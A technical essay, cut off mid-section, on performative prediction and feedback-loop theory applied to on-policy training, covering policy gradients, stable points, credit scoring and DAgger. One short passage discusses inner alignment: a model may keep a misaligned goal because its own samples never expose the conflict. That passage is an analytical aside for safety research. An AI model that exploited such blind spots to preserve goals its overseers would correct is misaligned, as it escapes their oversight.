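# Performative prediction and feedback-loop theory applied to on-policy training

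## How on-policy training makes its own data

On-policy training trains a machine-learning model on data that the model itself has just produced. A language model writes answers to a set of questions, a grader scores them, an update makes the better answers more likely, and the updated model writes the next batch. Robots that learn by trial and error often work the same way. The method fits badly with the statistics that machine learning inherited, which mostly assumes that the model had no part in producing the data.

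Three bodies of theory apply to learners that produce their own training data. Performative prediction, which dates from 2020, studies predictive models whose use changes the people or things they predict. Online learning studies learners that make repeated choices as data arrive, with few or no assumptions about where the data come from. A third line of work keeps the standard error bounds of statistics but weakens the assumption that the examples are independent. All three bear on what a model converges to when it keeps learning from its own output, and how good the resulting model is.

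### What a fixed data set buys

In supervised learning, the learner starts with n examples, each an input with its correct label, such as an X-ray and a diagnosis. In their lecture notes *A framework for supervised learning*, Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) make the usual assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is drawn independently from the same fixed, unknown distribution. The learner wants a rule with low risk, which is the expected loss on a new draw from that distribution. Because the distribution is unknown, the learner can't compute the risk, so it computes the average loss on the n examples and relies on the two being close.

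How close they are is a matter of arithmetic. Take one model, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and a loss that lies between 0 and 1. The n losses are then independent draws whose mean is exactly the risk, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of such draws can stray from its mean. The chance of a gap of t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Turned round, with probability at least 1 − δ,

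|average loss − risk| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the right-hand side is about 0.014. So if a model errs on 8% of the sample, we can be 95% confident that it errs on between 6.6% and 9.4% of the population. The bound does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the size of the model.

The learner picks a trained model because it did well on these examples, rather than fixing it in advance, and some of that success may be luck. The standard remedy is a bound that holds for every candidate at once. With K candidates, this adds ln K to ln(2/δ) under the square root, so a million candidates widen the margin only from 0.014 to 0.030. The bound still requires the sample and the future cases to come from the same distribution whichever candidate is chosen, and on-policy training breaks this condition.

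### One round of reinforcement learning

Nobody supplies correct labels in reinforcement learning. In the usual setting, described in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), an agent at each step observes a state (such as a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs), takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that picks the actions, here usually a neural network that gives a probability to each possible action. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), the trajectory is the finished answer, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models with rewards, notes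 that many implementations simplify further by treating the entire answer as a single action.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such training run, in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model and learned by reinforcement learning alone. In each round the current model wrote 8,192 answers, 16 to each question. Fixed rules scored the answers on whether the final result matched the known solution, whether a program passed its tests, and whether the answer kept to the required format. The trainer then subtracted the mean score of the 16 answers to the same question from each score and divided by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 were right and scored 1 while the rest scored 0, each right answer came out at about +1.7 and each wrong one at about −0.6. Updates raised the probability of answers with positive numbers and lowered that of the others. The model learned nothing from a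 question when all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, so the questions it could learn from changed as it improved.

Training split the 8,192 answers into 16 batches of 512 and used each batch for one update, and then the model wrote new answers. The run took 10,400 updates, or 650 such rounds. Over the run, the average answer grew steadily longer, and accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The late rounds therefore used a very different distribution of answers from the early ones, although the pool of questions and the scoring rules had not changed.

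The rule behind such updates is the policy gradient. Let z stand for a trajectory, R(z) for its total reward, and p(z; θ) for the probability that a model with parameters θ produces z. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[ R(z) ], with z drawn from p(z; θ)

The reward of a given trajectory does not contain θ, so J can change only because the probabilities of the trajectories change. The derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the fact that the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, which turns the slope of J back into an average that one can estimate by sampling. It then splits log p(z; θ) into three sums: the log-probability of the starting state, those of the actions, and those of the environment's moves from one state to the next. The starting state and the environment do not depend on θ. Their gradients are zero, and what remains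 is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(z) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ], with z drawn from the current model

where π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ. In words: for every sampled trajectory, find the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that its actions become more likely, weight that direction by the reward, and average. One may subtract a baseline from R(z), such as the average reward, which reduces the noise and leaves the expected direction alone. DeepSeek's comparison within groups of 16 is a version of this. Most implementations also add a KL penalty, with weight τ, which is a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model. In DeepSeek's run τ was 0.001, and the reference was itself replaced by the latest policy every 400 updates, so the anchor moved along with the ship.

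The average in the formula runs over trajectories from the current model, which makes the method on-policy. After an update, trajectories sampled earlier come from the wrong distribution. Off-policy methods still use such data. Deep Q-Networks, an earlier family of algorithms, store past experience in a replay buffer and draw on it repeatedly, and in offline reinforcement learning the whole data set is fixed and was collected by another policy. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) corrects for the mismatch by importance sampling, which weights each trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This weighting cannot make up for behaviour that the old policy never showed. According to Steier's survey, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions if the data do not cover what the target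 policy would do.

In practice, the boundary between the two kinds of training is gradual. At the sixteenth update of a round, DeepSeek's model was training on answers it had generated fifteen updates earlier. Its training objective also contains the same ratio of new to old probabilities, with a cap.

### Two ways in which i.i.d. fails

Two separate problems make on-policy data non-i.i.d., and they need different fixes.

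In on-policy training, the model of round t generates the data of round t, so the data distribution drifts as the model changes. Collecting more data does not prevent this drift. Even with infinitely many answers per round, and so no sampling error, the answers in round 600 would follow a different distribution from those in round 1.

The current parameters also depend on past samples. If the same model is trained twice with different random seeds, the two copies draw different answers by chance in the first round, receive different updates, and so sample from different distributions in the second. An early chance difference can therefore persist. A milder form of this problem exists even when the distribution is fixed. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the standard statistical guarantees assume a procedure selected before anyone examines the data, whereas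 real analysts propose new hypotheses after seeing the results of old ones. The model in round t is such a hypothesis, since it depends on the results of all earlier rounds.

Once round t begins, the current model is fixed, and the fresh answers are still independent draws from it. For right-or-wrong scores, the 8,192 answers of a DeepSeek round would estimate the model's success rate on that round's questions to within 0.015 at 95% confidence, by the same formula as before. This estimate applies to the model that wrote the answers. It does not carry over to the model one update later, because the trainer used those answers to change the model, which will now write different ones.

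Theoretical analyses can handle the dependence between rounds by conditioning on the earlier ones. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which studies training one model to imitate another, uses the fact that, given the history, the probability of seeing a question and answer is the probability of drawing that question times the probability that the current policy gives that answer. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) assumes only that the samples in a round are independent given the earlier rounds. If the environment can change arbitrarily, its bound leads to an algorithm that uses only the current batch because older data are out of date, which gives a theoretical reason for the practice of discarding old answers.

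For robots, consecutive samples within a trajectory are also coupled through the physics, as *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) stresses. An arm's current position largely determines where it will be a moment later, so a thousand steps may carry only as much information as far fewer independent samples. Error bounds for dependent data have to be looser to account for this.

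### Models that bring about their own distribution

Performative prediction models the drift itself mathematically. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy and so makes itself wrong. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that some forecast can still come true after publication. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast. The function's graph then crosses the unit square from left to right, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

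*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, carried this over to machine learning. Its central device is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. In ordinary supervised learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ. The basic theory assumes that the map has no memory, so using the same model twice produces the same distribution twice. This is exactly true for a language model that samples answers to a fixed pool of questions, but it is an idealisation for people who remember how a bank treated them last year.

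Write Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for the expected loss of model θ′ on the data that model θ brings about. The performative risk of a model is its loss on its own data, Risk(θ, D(θ)). Two kinds of model then deserve a name. A stable point is a model that retraining on its own induced data returns unchanged:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′

A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk:

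Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every θ′

The two lines differ by a single mark, but checking them requires different information. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, checking a stable point only requires collecting data under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether a better model turns up. Checking an optimum requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would produce, and the current data do not contain that information.

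A coin devised by Perdomo and colleagues shows how far apart the two can lie. The coin carries a visible feature X, either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so the prediction itself pushes the coin, with strength ε, and the loss is the squared error. Put μ and ε both at 0.2. The stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. For X = +1 the model there predicts heads 75% of the time, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The performative optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. There the model predicts 83% and heads comes up 77% of the time, so the model is wrong about the odds, and yet its average loss is lower, 0.183 against 0.188. A bolder prediction makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. If someone retrains this model on its own data, θ slips back to 0.267 and then on towards 0.25. (Retraining does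 not always settle down so politely; that depends on how strongly the data react.)

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the gap between retraining and the performative optimum as the difference between learning and steering. A model can lower its performative risk by fitting current data better (learning) or by shifting the data toward a distribution where low loss is easier to achieve (steering). Retraining only learns, while the performative optimum combines both.

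### When only the samples change, and when the world does too

Whether reinforcement learning on a language model is performative in this sense depends on what counts as the data. If the data are the sampled answers, it is fully performative. When the loss of an answer is the negative of its reward, the performative risk is −J(θ). The loss itself does not depend on θ, so all improvement comes from moving the distribution. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the policy gradient is pure steering. Unlike a bank, which has no formula for how its customers will react, the trainer can calculate this steering, because the part of D(θ) that moves is the model's own probabilities.

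If the data are instead the questions and the scoring rules, training is not performative. The correct solution to a mathematics problem, for example, stays the same whatever the model answers. A policy that is best for this fixed environment remains best after deployment, so the stable point and the performative optimum coincide.

The usual policy-gradient formula assumes that the environment does not respond to the policy, so its derivation sets the environment's gradient to zero. When the environment does respond, as when a recommender system alters what its users like, the formula omits part of the gradient. Importance weights are also wrong in this case, because they correct for a change of policy but assume a fixed environment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies policies that affect both the rewards and the transitions between states.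 According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most reinforcement-learning research ignores this effect, and the earlier work that models it aims only for stable policies. In the textbook account of training with human feedback, a reward model fitted to human preferences stands in for the environment. While developers keep the reward model fixed, only the samples change with the policy. If they refit it on ratings of the latest model's answers, the rewards change too.

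Where such loops settle also matters for inner alignment, which concerns whether the goals a trained model pursues match its training objective. The two can differ when another goal earns the same reward on the training data.

In on-policy training, the model helps determine what its training data include. Suppose a model has settled on a style of answer that its grader scores highly and hardly ever tries anything else. Situations in which its goal and the objective would conflict may then almost never appear in its samples, so the updates have nothing to correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call stable points echo chambers for a related reason, because the data collected there never provide evidence against the model. To know which goals training leaves in place, one must therefore know both the objective and where the feedback loop settles.

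A second worry is that on-policy training may let a model influence the text it learns from. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls training on a fixed body of text "consequence-blind" because nothing the model does can alter that text. The post adds that this assumption fails when models train on text written by AI systems. In on-policy training, AI systems write all the answers.

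## A credit-scoring model retrained on people who react to it

A bank fits a model to its past loans, scores new applicants with it, and refits it from time to time on recent data. The scores change that data. An applicant with a poor score pays a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other applicants find out which features the model uses, and pay down a card or close a credit line before they apply. Each refit therefore uses data that the previous model helped to shape. The bank wants to know whether this process settles, and whether the model it settles on is any good.

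Perdomo and colleagues answered both questions for cases where the loss and people's reactions are smooth enough. Their coin example shows much of the answer, and one can work it out entirely by hand.

### The coin, round by round

The coin's model predicts 1/2 + θX, while the true probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Under squared error the best prediction is the true probability, so refitting on the data that θ brings about gives

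new θ = μ + ε · old θ

With μ = ε = 0.2 again, suppose the first model has θ = 0, so it predicts 50% every time. Retraining then produces θ = 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, 0.2496 and so on, approaching the stable point, 0.25. Each round reduces the remaining distance to a fifth of what it was, because ε is a fifth.

The performative risk has two sources, the error in the predicted probability and the randomness of the coin itself:

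Risk(θ, D(θ)) = (θ − μ − εθ)² + 1/4 − (μ + εθ)² = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

At the stable point the prediction is exact, and the coin's randomness accounts for the whole risk of 0.1875. At the performative optimum, θ = 1/3, prediction error adds 0.0044, but the randomness contributes only 0.1789, for a total of 0.1833. Retraining therefore ends at a model whose risk is about 2% higher than the lowest achievable.

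### The learning term and the steering term

The slope of the performative risk shows why retraining stops short. Write p(z; θ) for the probability of data point z under D(θ), and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on it. The performative risk is the sum of p(z; θ) · ℓ(z; θ) over all z. Since θ appears in both factors, the product rule gives two terms:

∇Risk(θ, D(θ)) = E[ ∇ℓ(z; θ) ] + E[ ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ log p(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

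The term with ∇ℓ is the learning term and the term with ∇ log p is the steering term, matching the two ways of lowering the risk described earlier. For the coin, they are 2(θ − μ − εθ) and −2εθ. At θ = 0.25, the learning term is zero and the steering term is −0.1, so a slightly larger θ would lower the risk. At θ = 1/3, they are +0.133 and −0.133 and cancel.

Retraining follows only the learning term, because each refit treats the latest data as given. The bank has little alternative, since it has data only on the models it has used. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare its position to a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns what each slot machine pays only by playing it. Each possible model is a machine, although the bank sees all the data that a model brings about and not just a payoff. The bank could also deploy slightly perturbed models and estimate the slope from the results. *Partially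 Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) proves guarantees for a method of this kind, but only if the performative risk is convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere. In the coin example, the risk curves downward once ε exceeds 1/2, because the coefficient 1 − 2ε turns negative, yet retraining still converges for every ε below 1.

Policy gradient follows only the steering term. With a loss of −R(z), which doesn't depend on θ, ∇ℓ is zero, and what remains is −E[ R(z) · ∇ log p(z; θ) ], or −∇J(θ). This is still true with a KL penalty. The penalty adds a term that does depend on θ, τ · log(p(z; θ)/p(z; reference)), to the loss, but its contribution to the learning term is τ · E[ ∇ log p(z; θ) ], which is always zero because the probabilities sum to one for every θ.

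The bank and the reinforcement-learning trainer each use the part of the gradient that the other leaves out, so results about where retraining ends up do not carry over to policy gradient without further argument.

### What a stable policy is

Applied literally to reinforcement learning, the definition of a stable point makes every policy stable, including one that answers at random. When the loss is minus the reward, the loss of any model θ′ on the data that θ brings about is minus the average reward of the trajectories θ sampled. This loss doesn't depend on θ′, so no θ′ can improve on it.

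The definition regains its content if the refit can choose a new policy and judge it on the old trajectories by importance weighting:

Risk(θ′, D(θ)) = −E[ (p(z; θ′)/p(z; θ)) · R(z) ] = −J(θ′), with z drawn from D(θ)

This holds as long as θ gives some probability to everything that θ′ would do. In a fixed environment, the environment's own probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the trainer can compute the ratio. The right-hand side no longer contains θ, so one refit on unlimited data finds the best policy, and only a best policy is stable. In their closing discussion, Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining in reinforcement learning as a form of off-policy learning that finds the best policy for each collected batch. They hoped their tools would help explain when such methods converge.

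The condition about what θ tries matters in practice. Suppose a policy always gives answer A, but answer B would earn twice as much. If the refit may only choose among behaviours that the data cover, the policy is stable. Neural policies rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a small enough probability has the same effect. If B has a one-in-a-million chance each time, a round of 8,192 answers is more than 99% likely not to contain it. In a fixed environment, a policy may therefore be stable because it is the best one or because it has stopped trying alternatives, and we cannot tell which by refitting it on its own data.

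### When retraining settles

For predictive models, Perdomo and colleagues proved a convergence theorem that rests on three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move. If two models lie a distance d apart, the distributions they bring about lie at most εd apart. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
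- The smoothness L limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, changes when a data point moves by one unit. (The original theorem asks for the same limit when the parameters move.)
- The curvature m is the least amount by which the loss bends upward around its minimum. Statisticians call a loss with m above zero strongly convex.

The theorem is that if two models are a distance d apart, their refits are at most ρd apart, where ρ = εL/m. To prove it, suppose we deploy both models and refit each on the data it produces, giving refits A and B. On the data used to fit B, the average slope of the loss at B is zero, because B minimizes the loss there. The data used to fit A differ from these by at most εd, so the slope at B on those data is at most Lεd. A loss with curvature at least m and slope s at some point has its minimum within s/m of that point. A minimizes the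 loss on the data used to fit it, so A lies within εLd/m = ρd of B.

If ρ is below 1, refitting therefore brings any two models closer together. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, refitting leaves exactly one model unchanged, and repeated refitting converges to it from any start. This is the stable model, and after t rounds the distance to it is at most ρᵗ times the initial distance. For the coin, L and m are both 2, so ρ equals ε. Starting 0.25 away, retraining needs 4 rounds to come within 0.001 of the stable model when ρ is 0.2, and 53 when ρ is 0.9.

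A second theorem limits how far the stable model can lie from the performative optimum. Let K be the most that a model's loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Then

distance between stable point and optimum ≤ 2εK/m

To see why, let d be the distance between the stable model and the optimum. Because of the curvature, the optimum's loss on the stable model's data is at least md²/2 higher than the stable model's. But the optimum's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on its own data. Switching from the optimum's data to the stable model's data therefore raises the optimum's loss by at least md²/2. The switch can raise it by at most Kεd, so d is at most 2Kε/m. For the coin, with θ allowed to range from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.4, and the true gap is 0.083.

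The bank moves first and applicants respond, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The performative optimum is the model the bank would choose if it could foresee their response. A bank that keeps refitting its model to new data without this foresight still ends up near the optimum if applicants react weakly enough.

### Where it cycles or runs away

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that every condition is needed by building, for each one, a small problem in which that condition fails and retraining never settles. In the table, θ is a single number and the outcome y is not random.

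| Condition that fails | Loss | Outcome under model θ | Successive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data respond without jumps | (y − θ)² | y = 0 if θ ≥ 1/2, otherwise 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| Positive curvature | yθ, with θ from −1 to 1 | y = εθ | 1, −1, 1, −1, … |
| Smooth loss | A curved loss with a kink | y = εθ | 2, −1/(2ε), 2, … |
| ρ below 1 | (y − θ)² | y = 1 + εθ, here with ε = 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, … |

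The example without curvature is the most surprising, because it cycles however small ε is. The loss yθ is linear in θ, so its minimum lies at one end of the allowed range unless y is zero. Any positive y moves the next model to −1, which makes y negative and moves the following model to +1. Zero is the stable point, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point. In ordinary statistics, a lack of curvature only slows the fit, but here it can prevent convergence.

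The example with a jump has no stable point, and real decisions often have jumps too. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Pupils just below the cutoff graduate much more often than pupils just above it. A small change in the model can move a pupil across the cutoff, so outcomes do not change smoothly with the model.

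### A simulated bank

To test the theory in a setting closer to lending, Perdomo and colleagues used data on 18,357 loan applicants from a public data set on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. About 45% of the applicants had defaulted. The simulated bank used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, on ten features, with a small penalty on large parameters to give the loss its curvature. Applicants could change how much of their credit they were using and how many open credit lines and real-estate loans they had.

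Each applicant weighed a lower predicted risk against a penalty for changing their features. The penalty grew with the square of the change and shrank as ε increased. The best response is to shift the three features from x to x − εθ, where θ is the model's weights on them. If the bank deploys θ′ instead of θ, the same person's features differ by ε times the distance between θ and θ′, so ε is also the sensitivity in the theorem. Changing a feature did not affect whether the applicant defaulted, so the changes only gamed the model.

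Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. The researchers saw the same pattern, at a slower pace, when they took a single gradient step after each deployment instead of fully refitting the model. In a version with only two features, they could draw the whole risk surface. There, weak reactions led to a stable point close to the optimum, while strong reactions made the models swing back and forth.

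Almost none of these runs satisfied the theorem's conditions. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 gave a ρ below 1. No value met the stricter condition for single gradient steps, so the single-step runs that converged did so without a guarantee. The penalty gave the loss a curvature m of only about 0.05, while L was roughly 2.5, so ε had to stay below about 0.02 for ρ to be below 1. The theorem has to cover the worst case for a reaction of a given strength, and applicants who all shift their features in the same simple way are probably far from that.

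The simulation is weaker evidence about real banks than about the theorem. The applicants' records are real, but a formula determines how they react to the model. In the simulation, every applicant knows the model's weights and finds it equally hard to change their features, and nobody defaults because of a higher interest rate.

### Updating after every sample

The convergence theorem assumes that the bank knows the induced distribution exactly. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining on finite samples ends up close to the stable point, but their proof requires ρ below 1/2 and very large samples. The sample size in their bound grows like (1/r)^d, where r is the desired distance from the stable point and d is the number of dimensions in the data. With ten features and an outcome, d is 11, so halving r multiplies the sample size in each round by about 2,000.

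On-policy training updates far more often than full retraining, and on far fewer samples. In the extreme case, training draws one example from the current model's distribution, takes one gradient step, deploys the result and repeats. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analysed this procedure in 2020. Their theorem, as restated by Farina and Perdomo, shows that the expected squared distance to the stable point falls in proportion to 1/T after T updates if ρ is below 1, the same condition as for full retraining. For very small steps, the founding paper had proved convergence only for ε below m/(L + m) and left open whether it extends up to m/L. The 2020 theorem shows that it does. The DeepSeek run described earlier, with sixteen updates to a round, falls between one-sample updating and a full refit.

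Sampling from the current model does not by itself make a method optimise performative risk. The gradient step in this procedure uses only the learning term, ∇ℓ on the fresh example, so the method goes to the same stable point as full retraining, past or short of the optimum.

### Neural networks

The theorem also needs a loss that curves upward in the model's parameters, which neural networks do not have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this requirement by measuring both people's reactions and the loss's curvature in terms of predictions. People react to the score they receive, and two networks with quite different parameters may give identical scores. Squared error curves upward as a function of the prediction even when it does not as a function of the parameters. With these measures, retraining again contracts if a ratio much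 like ρ is below 1. Since a network can't represent every function exactly, retraining is guaranteed to converge only to a neighbourhood of the stable predictor, and this neighbourhood shrinks as the network's approximation improves.

This result requires a stricter assumption about the data. Mofakhami and colleagues measure changes in the distribution by the χ² divergence, which is infinite if one model leads to cases that never occur under another. The model may therefore change how common each kind of applicant is, but may not create new kinds. The simulated applicants above violate this assumption because they shift their features by an amount that depends on θ. The earth mover's distance can't simply replace the χ² divergence, because the same paper gives an example in which retraining then alternates between two models forever.

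Another experiment tested the method on the same credit data with a different model of applicants. The bank rejects each applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant c, and a rejected applicant returns with the three changeable features of another, randomly chosen applicant. The theory guarantees convergence for networks if c is above about 0.67, and a small two-layer network converged at c = 0.7 and c = 0.9, as predicted. But at c = 0.9 every applicant faces at least a 90% chance of rejection, whatever the model predicts. The guarantee therefore applies when the model has little influence over who changes their features, which is again a case of weak feedback.

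They are more optimistic about the stable network. It trains on the same applicant outcomes with the values of the changeable features shuffled, so it should learn to rely less on those features and more on ones that applicants can't easily manipulate.

### Strong feedback

When ρ exceeds 1, a stable model may still exist, but it can be hard to find. Perdomo and colleagues proved that at least one exists if the parameters lie in a bounded range, the loss is convex and the data respond to the model without jumps, however strongly they respond. According to Farina and Perdomo, Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2026 that once ρ is above 1 by some fixed margin, finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete, even for smooth and strongly convex losses. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. The best-known example is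 finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. If the bank may draw at random from several models, a stable mixture is much easier to find.

Worst-case hardness results like this rule out an efficient method that works for every problem with ρ above 1, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. Particular problems can still be tractable, so it is useful to identify the extra structure that makes them so.

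Lee and Zrnic found that if a share w of the data comes from a source the model does not influence, the condition for convergence loosens from ρ < 1 to (1 − w)ρ < 1. With ρ = 3, more than two thirds of the data must come from that source. If the source drifts, the stable point drifts too. Retraining can follow it, with an error that grows with the total distance the stable point moves.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, needs much less independence, in exchange for a stronger assumption about how people react. His running example is a video platform that predicts watch time and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. Let q(x) be the quality of video x, which does not depend on the model, and h(x) the prediction of the deployed model. He assumes that the average watch time is

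a · q(x) + b · h(x)

with a above zero. This is the affine-response assumption: a fixed part, plus a multiple of whatever the model predicted. Hardt calls the fixed part a stable signal. The mix of videos that people see may change in any way at all, as long as no kind of video disappears.

The platform refits by least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared prediction, and can fit each video separately. Minimising the loss for one video gives

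new h = (a · q + b · old h) / (1 + λ)

When b is smaller in size than 1 + λ, this converges to

h = a/(1 + λ − b) · q

Convergence follows from the same contraction argument as before. The penalty adds curvature, so a large enough λ makes retraining converge for any b. The new result is that the endpoint is always a positive multiple of q, so the final model ranks videos by quality however strong the feedback was.

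Suppose a = 1 and b = 3, so that the model's influence is three times as strong as that of quality. The first model wrongly predicts −1 for a good video with q = 1. Without a penalty, the next predictions are −2, −5 and −14, and they keep falling with every refit. With λ = 6, they are −0.29, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.21, and they approach 0.25. The starting error fades because each round multiplies it by 3/7, while the video's quality affects the new data in every round.

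In this example, the original, unpenalised loss also has a stable point, at h = −0.5. A model at that point predicts that a good video will do badly and hides it, which makes the prediction come true. So stability, even with zero prediction error, doesn't show that a model has learned anything about quality. Here the penalised model is clearly better, although it is not stable in the original sense.

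But the penalised model is badly wrong about amounts. At its endpoint it predicts 0.25, while the actual outcome is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75. This is acceptable for a platform that only needs an ordering, but not for a bank that sets interest rates from predicted default probabilities. Hardt states that only the direction of the signal survives, but gives a way to recover the rest. The ratio of two successive changes in the model equals b/(1 + λ), so two refits are enough to calculate b and, from it, the stable signal. The calculation fails if the strength of feedback or the signal changes from round to round.

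Shrinking predictions also doesn't reduce feedback if people respond only to the ranking. For that case, Hardt drops the penalty and instead rescales the model to a fixed overall size before each deployment. For any positive b, the model's direction then converges to that of q, unless it starts out exactly opposite. Convergence is slower the larger b is relative to a. Hardt also extends the results to logistic regression, if the log-odds of the outcome respond affinely, and to one-sample updating of linear models. He applies the same reasoning to language models trained on their own text.

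The most important assumption is that b is the same for everyone. Hardt works out what happens when it varies. Each prediction then settles at its own multiple of the signal, a · q(x)/(1 + λ − b(x)), so the ranking can change. With λ = 6 and a = 1, the prediction for a video of quality 1 with no feedback settles at 0.14, while the prediction for a video of quality 0.8 with b = 3 settles at 0.20, so the worse video ranks higher. A heavier penalty would restore the order here, because it shrinks all predictions until the feedback has little effect. In lending, b almost certainly varies, since a higher interest rate is more likely to push a borrower into default if they have little money to spare. A bank that retrained with a modest penalty could therefore rank applicants partly by how easily its own rates would push them into default.

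## Imitation learning on the learner's own states

A car can learn to steer from recordings of a human driver by supervised learning, with each camera image as the input and the human's steering as the label. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that has learned from people who keep to the middle of the road. When the car drives itself, it steers slightly wrong, drifts towards the edge, and sees views that no recording contains. It has no examples of how to get back, because the human drivers never needed to.

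The mismatch is in the occupancy, the share of time a policy spends in each state. The recordings follow the expert's occupancy, but the car must drive under its own. Like the bank, the car influences the data on which it must perform. But the expert's answer in a given state doesn't depend on which policy got there. A bad score may cause a loan applicant to default, whereas the correct steering at the edge of the road is the same for every car.

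### What one mistake costs

Suppose a policy errs with probability e at each step in states the expert visits, and that its first error leads to unfamiliar states where it gets every later step wrong. The chance that it has left the expert's path by step t is 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ, which is close to te when te is small. Over a task of H steps, the expected number of wrong steps is therefore about eH²/2 when eH is small. With e = 0.001, the exact sum is about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 370 in a task of 1,000. If errors didn't affect later steps, the expected counts would be 0.1 and 1.

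*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the general bound. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, a policy with error e on the expert's states has a total loss over H steps at most H²e above the expert's. In some tasks, the extra loss does grow with the square of H.

A policy whose error is e on the states it visits itself has a better bound. Its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uHe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The proof compares a run in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest with a run in which the policy acts for one more step before the expert takes over. The costs of the two runs differ only if the policy disagrees with the expert at that extra step, and then by at most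 u, because the expert finishes both runs. Replacing the expert with the policy at all H steps takes H such changes, and the chances of disagreement add up to He.

If the expert can steer back from the edge of the road, u is small and doesn't grow with the length of the task. But if the first wrong turn leads over a cliff, u is about H and the new bound is no better than the old one.

### DAgger

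To have a low error on its own states, a policy must train on them, but nobody knows which states those are until the policy exists. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed to get round this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task. The expert doesn't steer, but labels every state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
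3. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, the learner returns the policy that does best in separate test runs.

In early rounds, the expert may take some of the actions so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with irrelevant states. The expert's share of actions must shrink so that its average over the rounds goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

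In the notation of the bank example, D(θ) is the distribution of states that policy θ visits, each labeled with the expert's action, and Risk(θ′, D(θ)) is how badly θ′ imitates the expert on those states. DAgger is then repeated retraining, except that each refit uses the data from every round so far instead of only the latest.

### The no-regret argument

In each round t of online learning, a learner chooses θₜ and then receives a loss function, which may be picked by an adversary who knows that choice. The regret after T rounds is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round goes to zero as T grows, whatever loss functions it receives.

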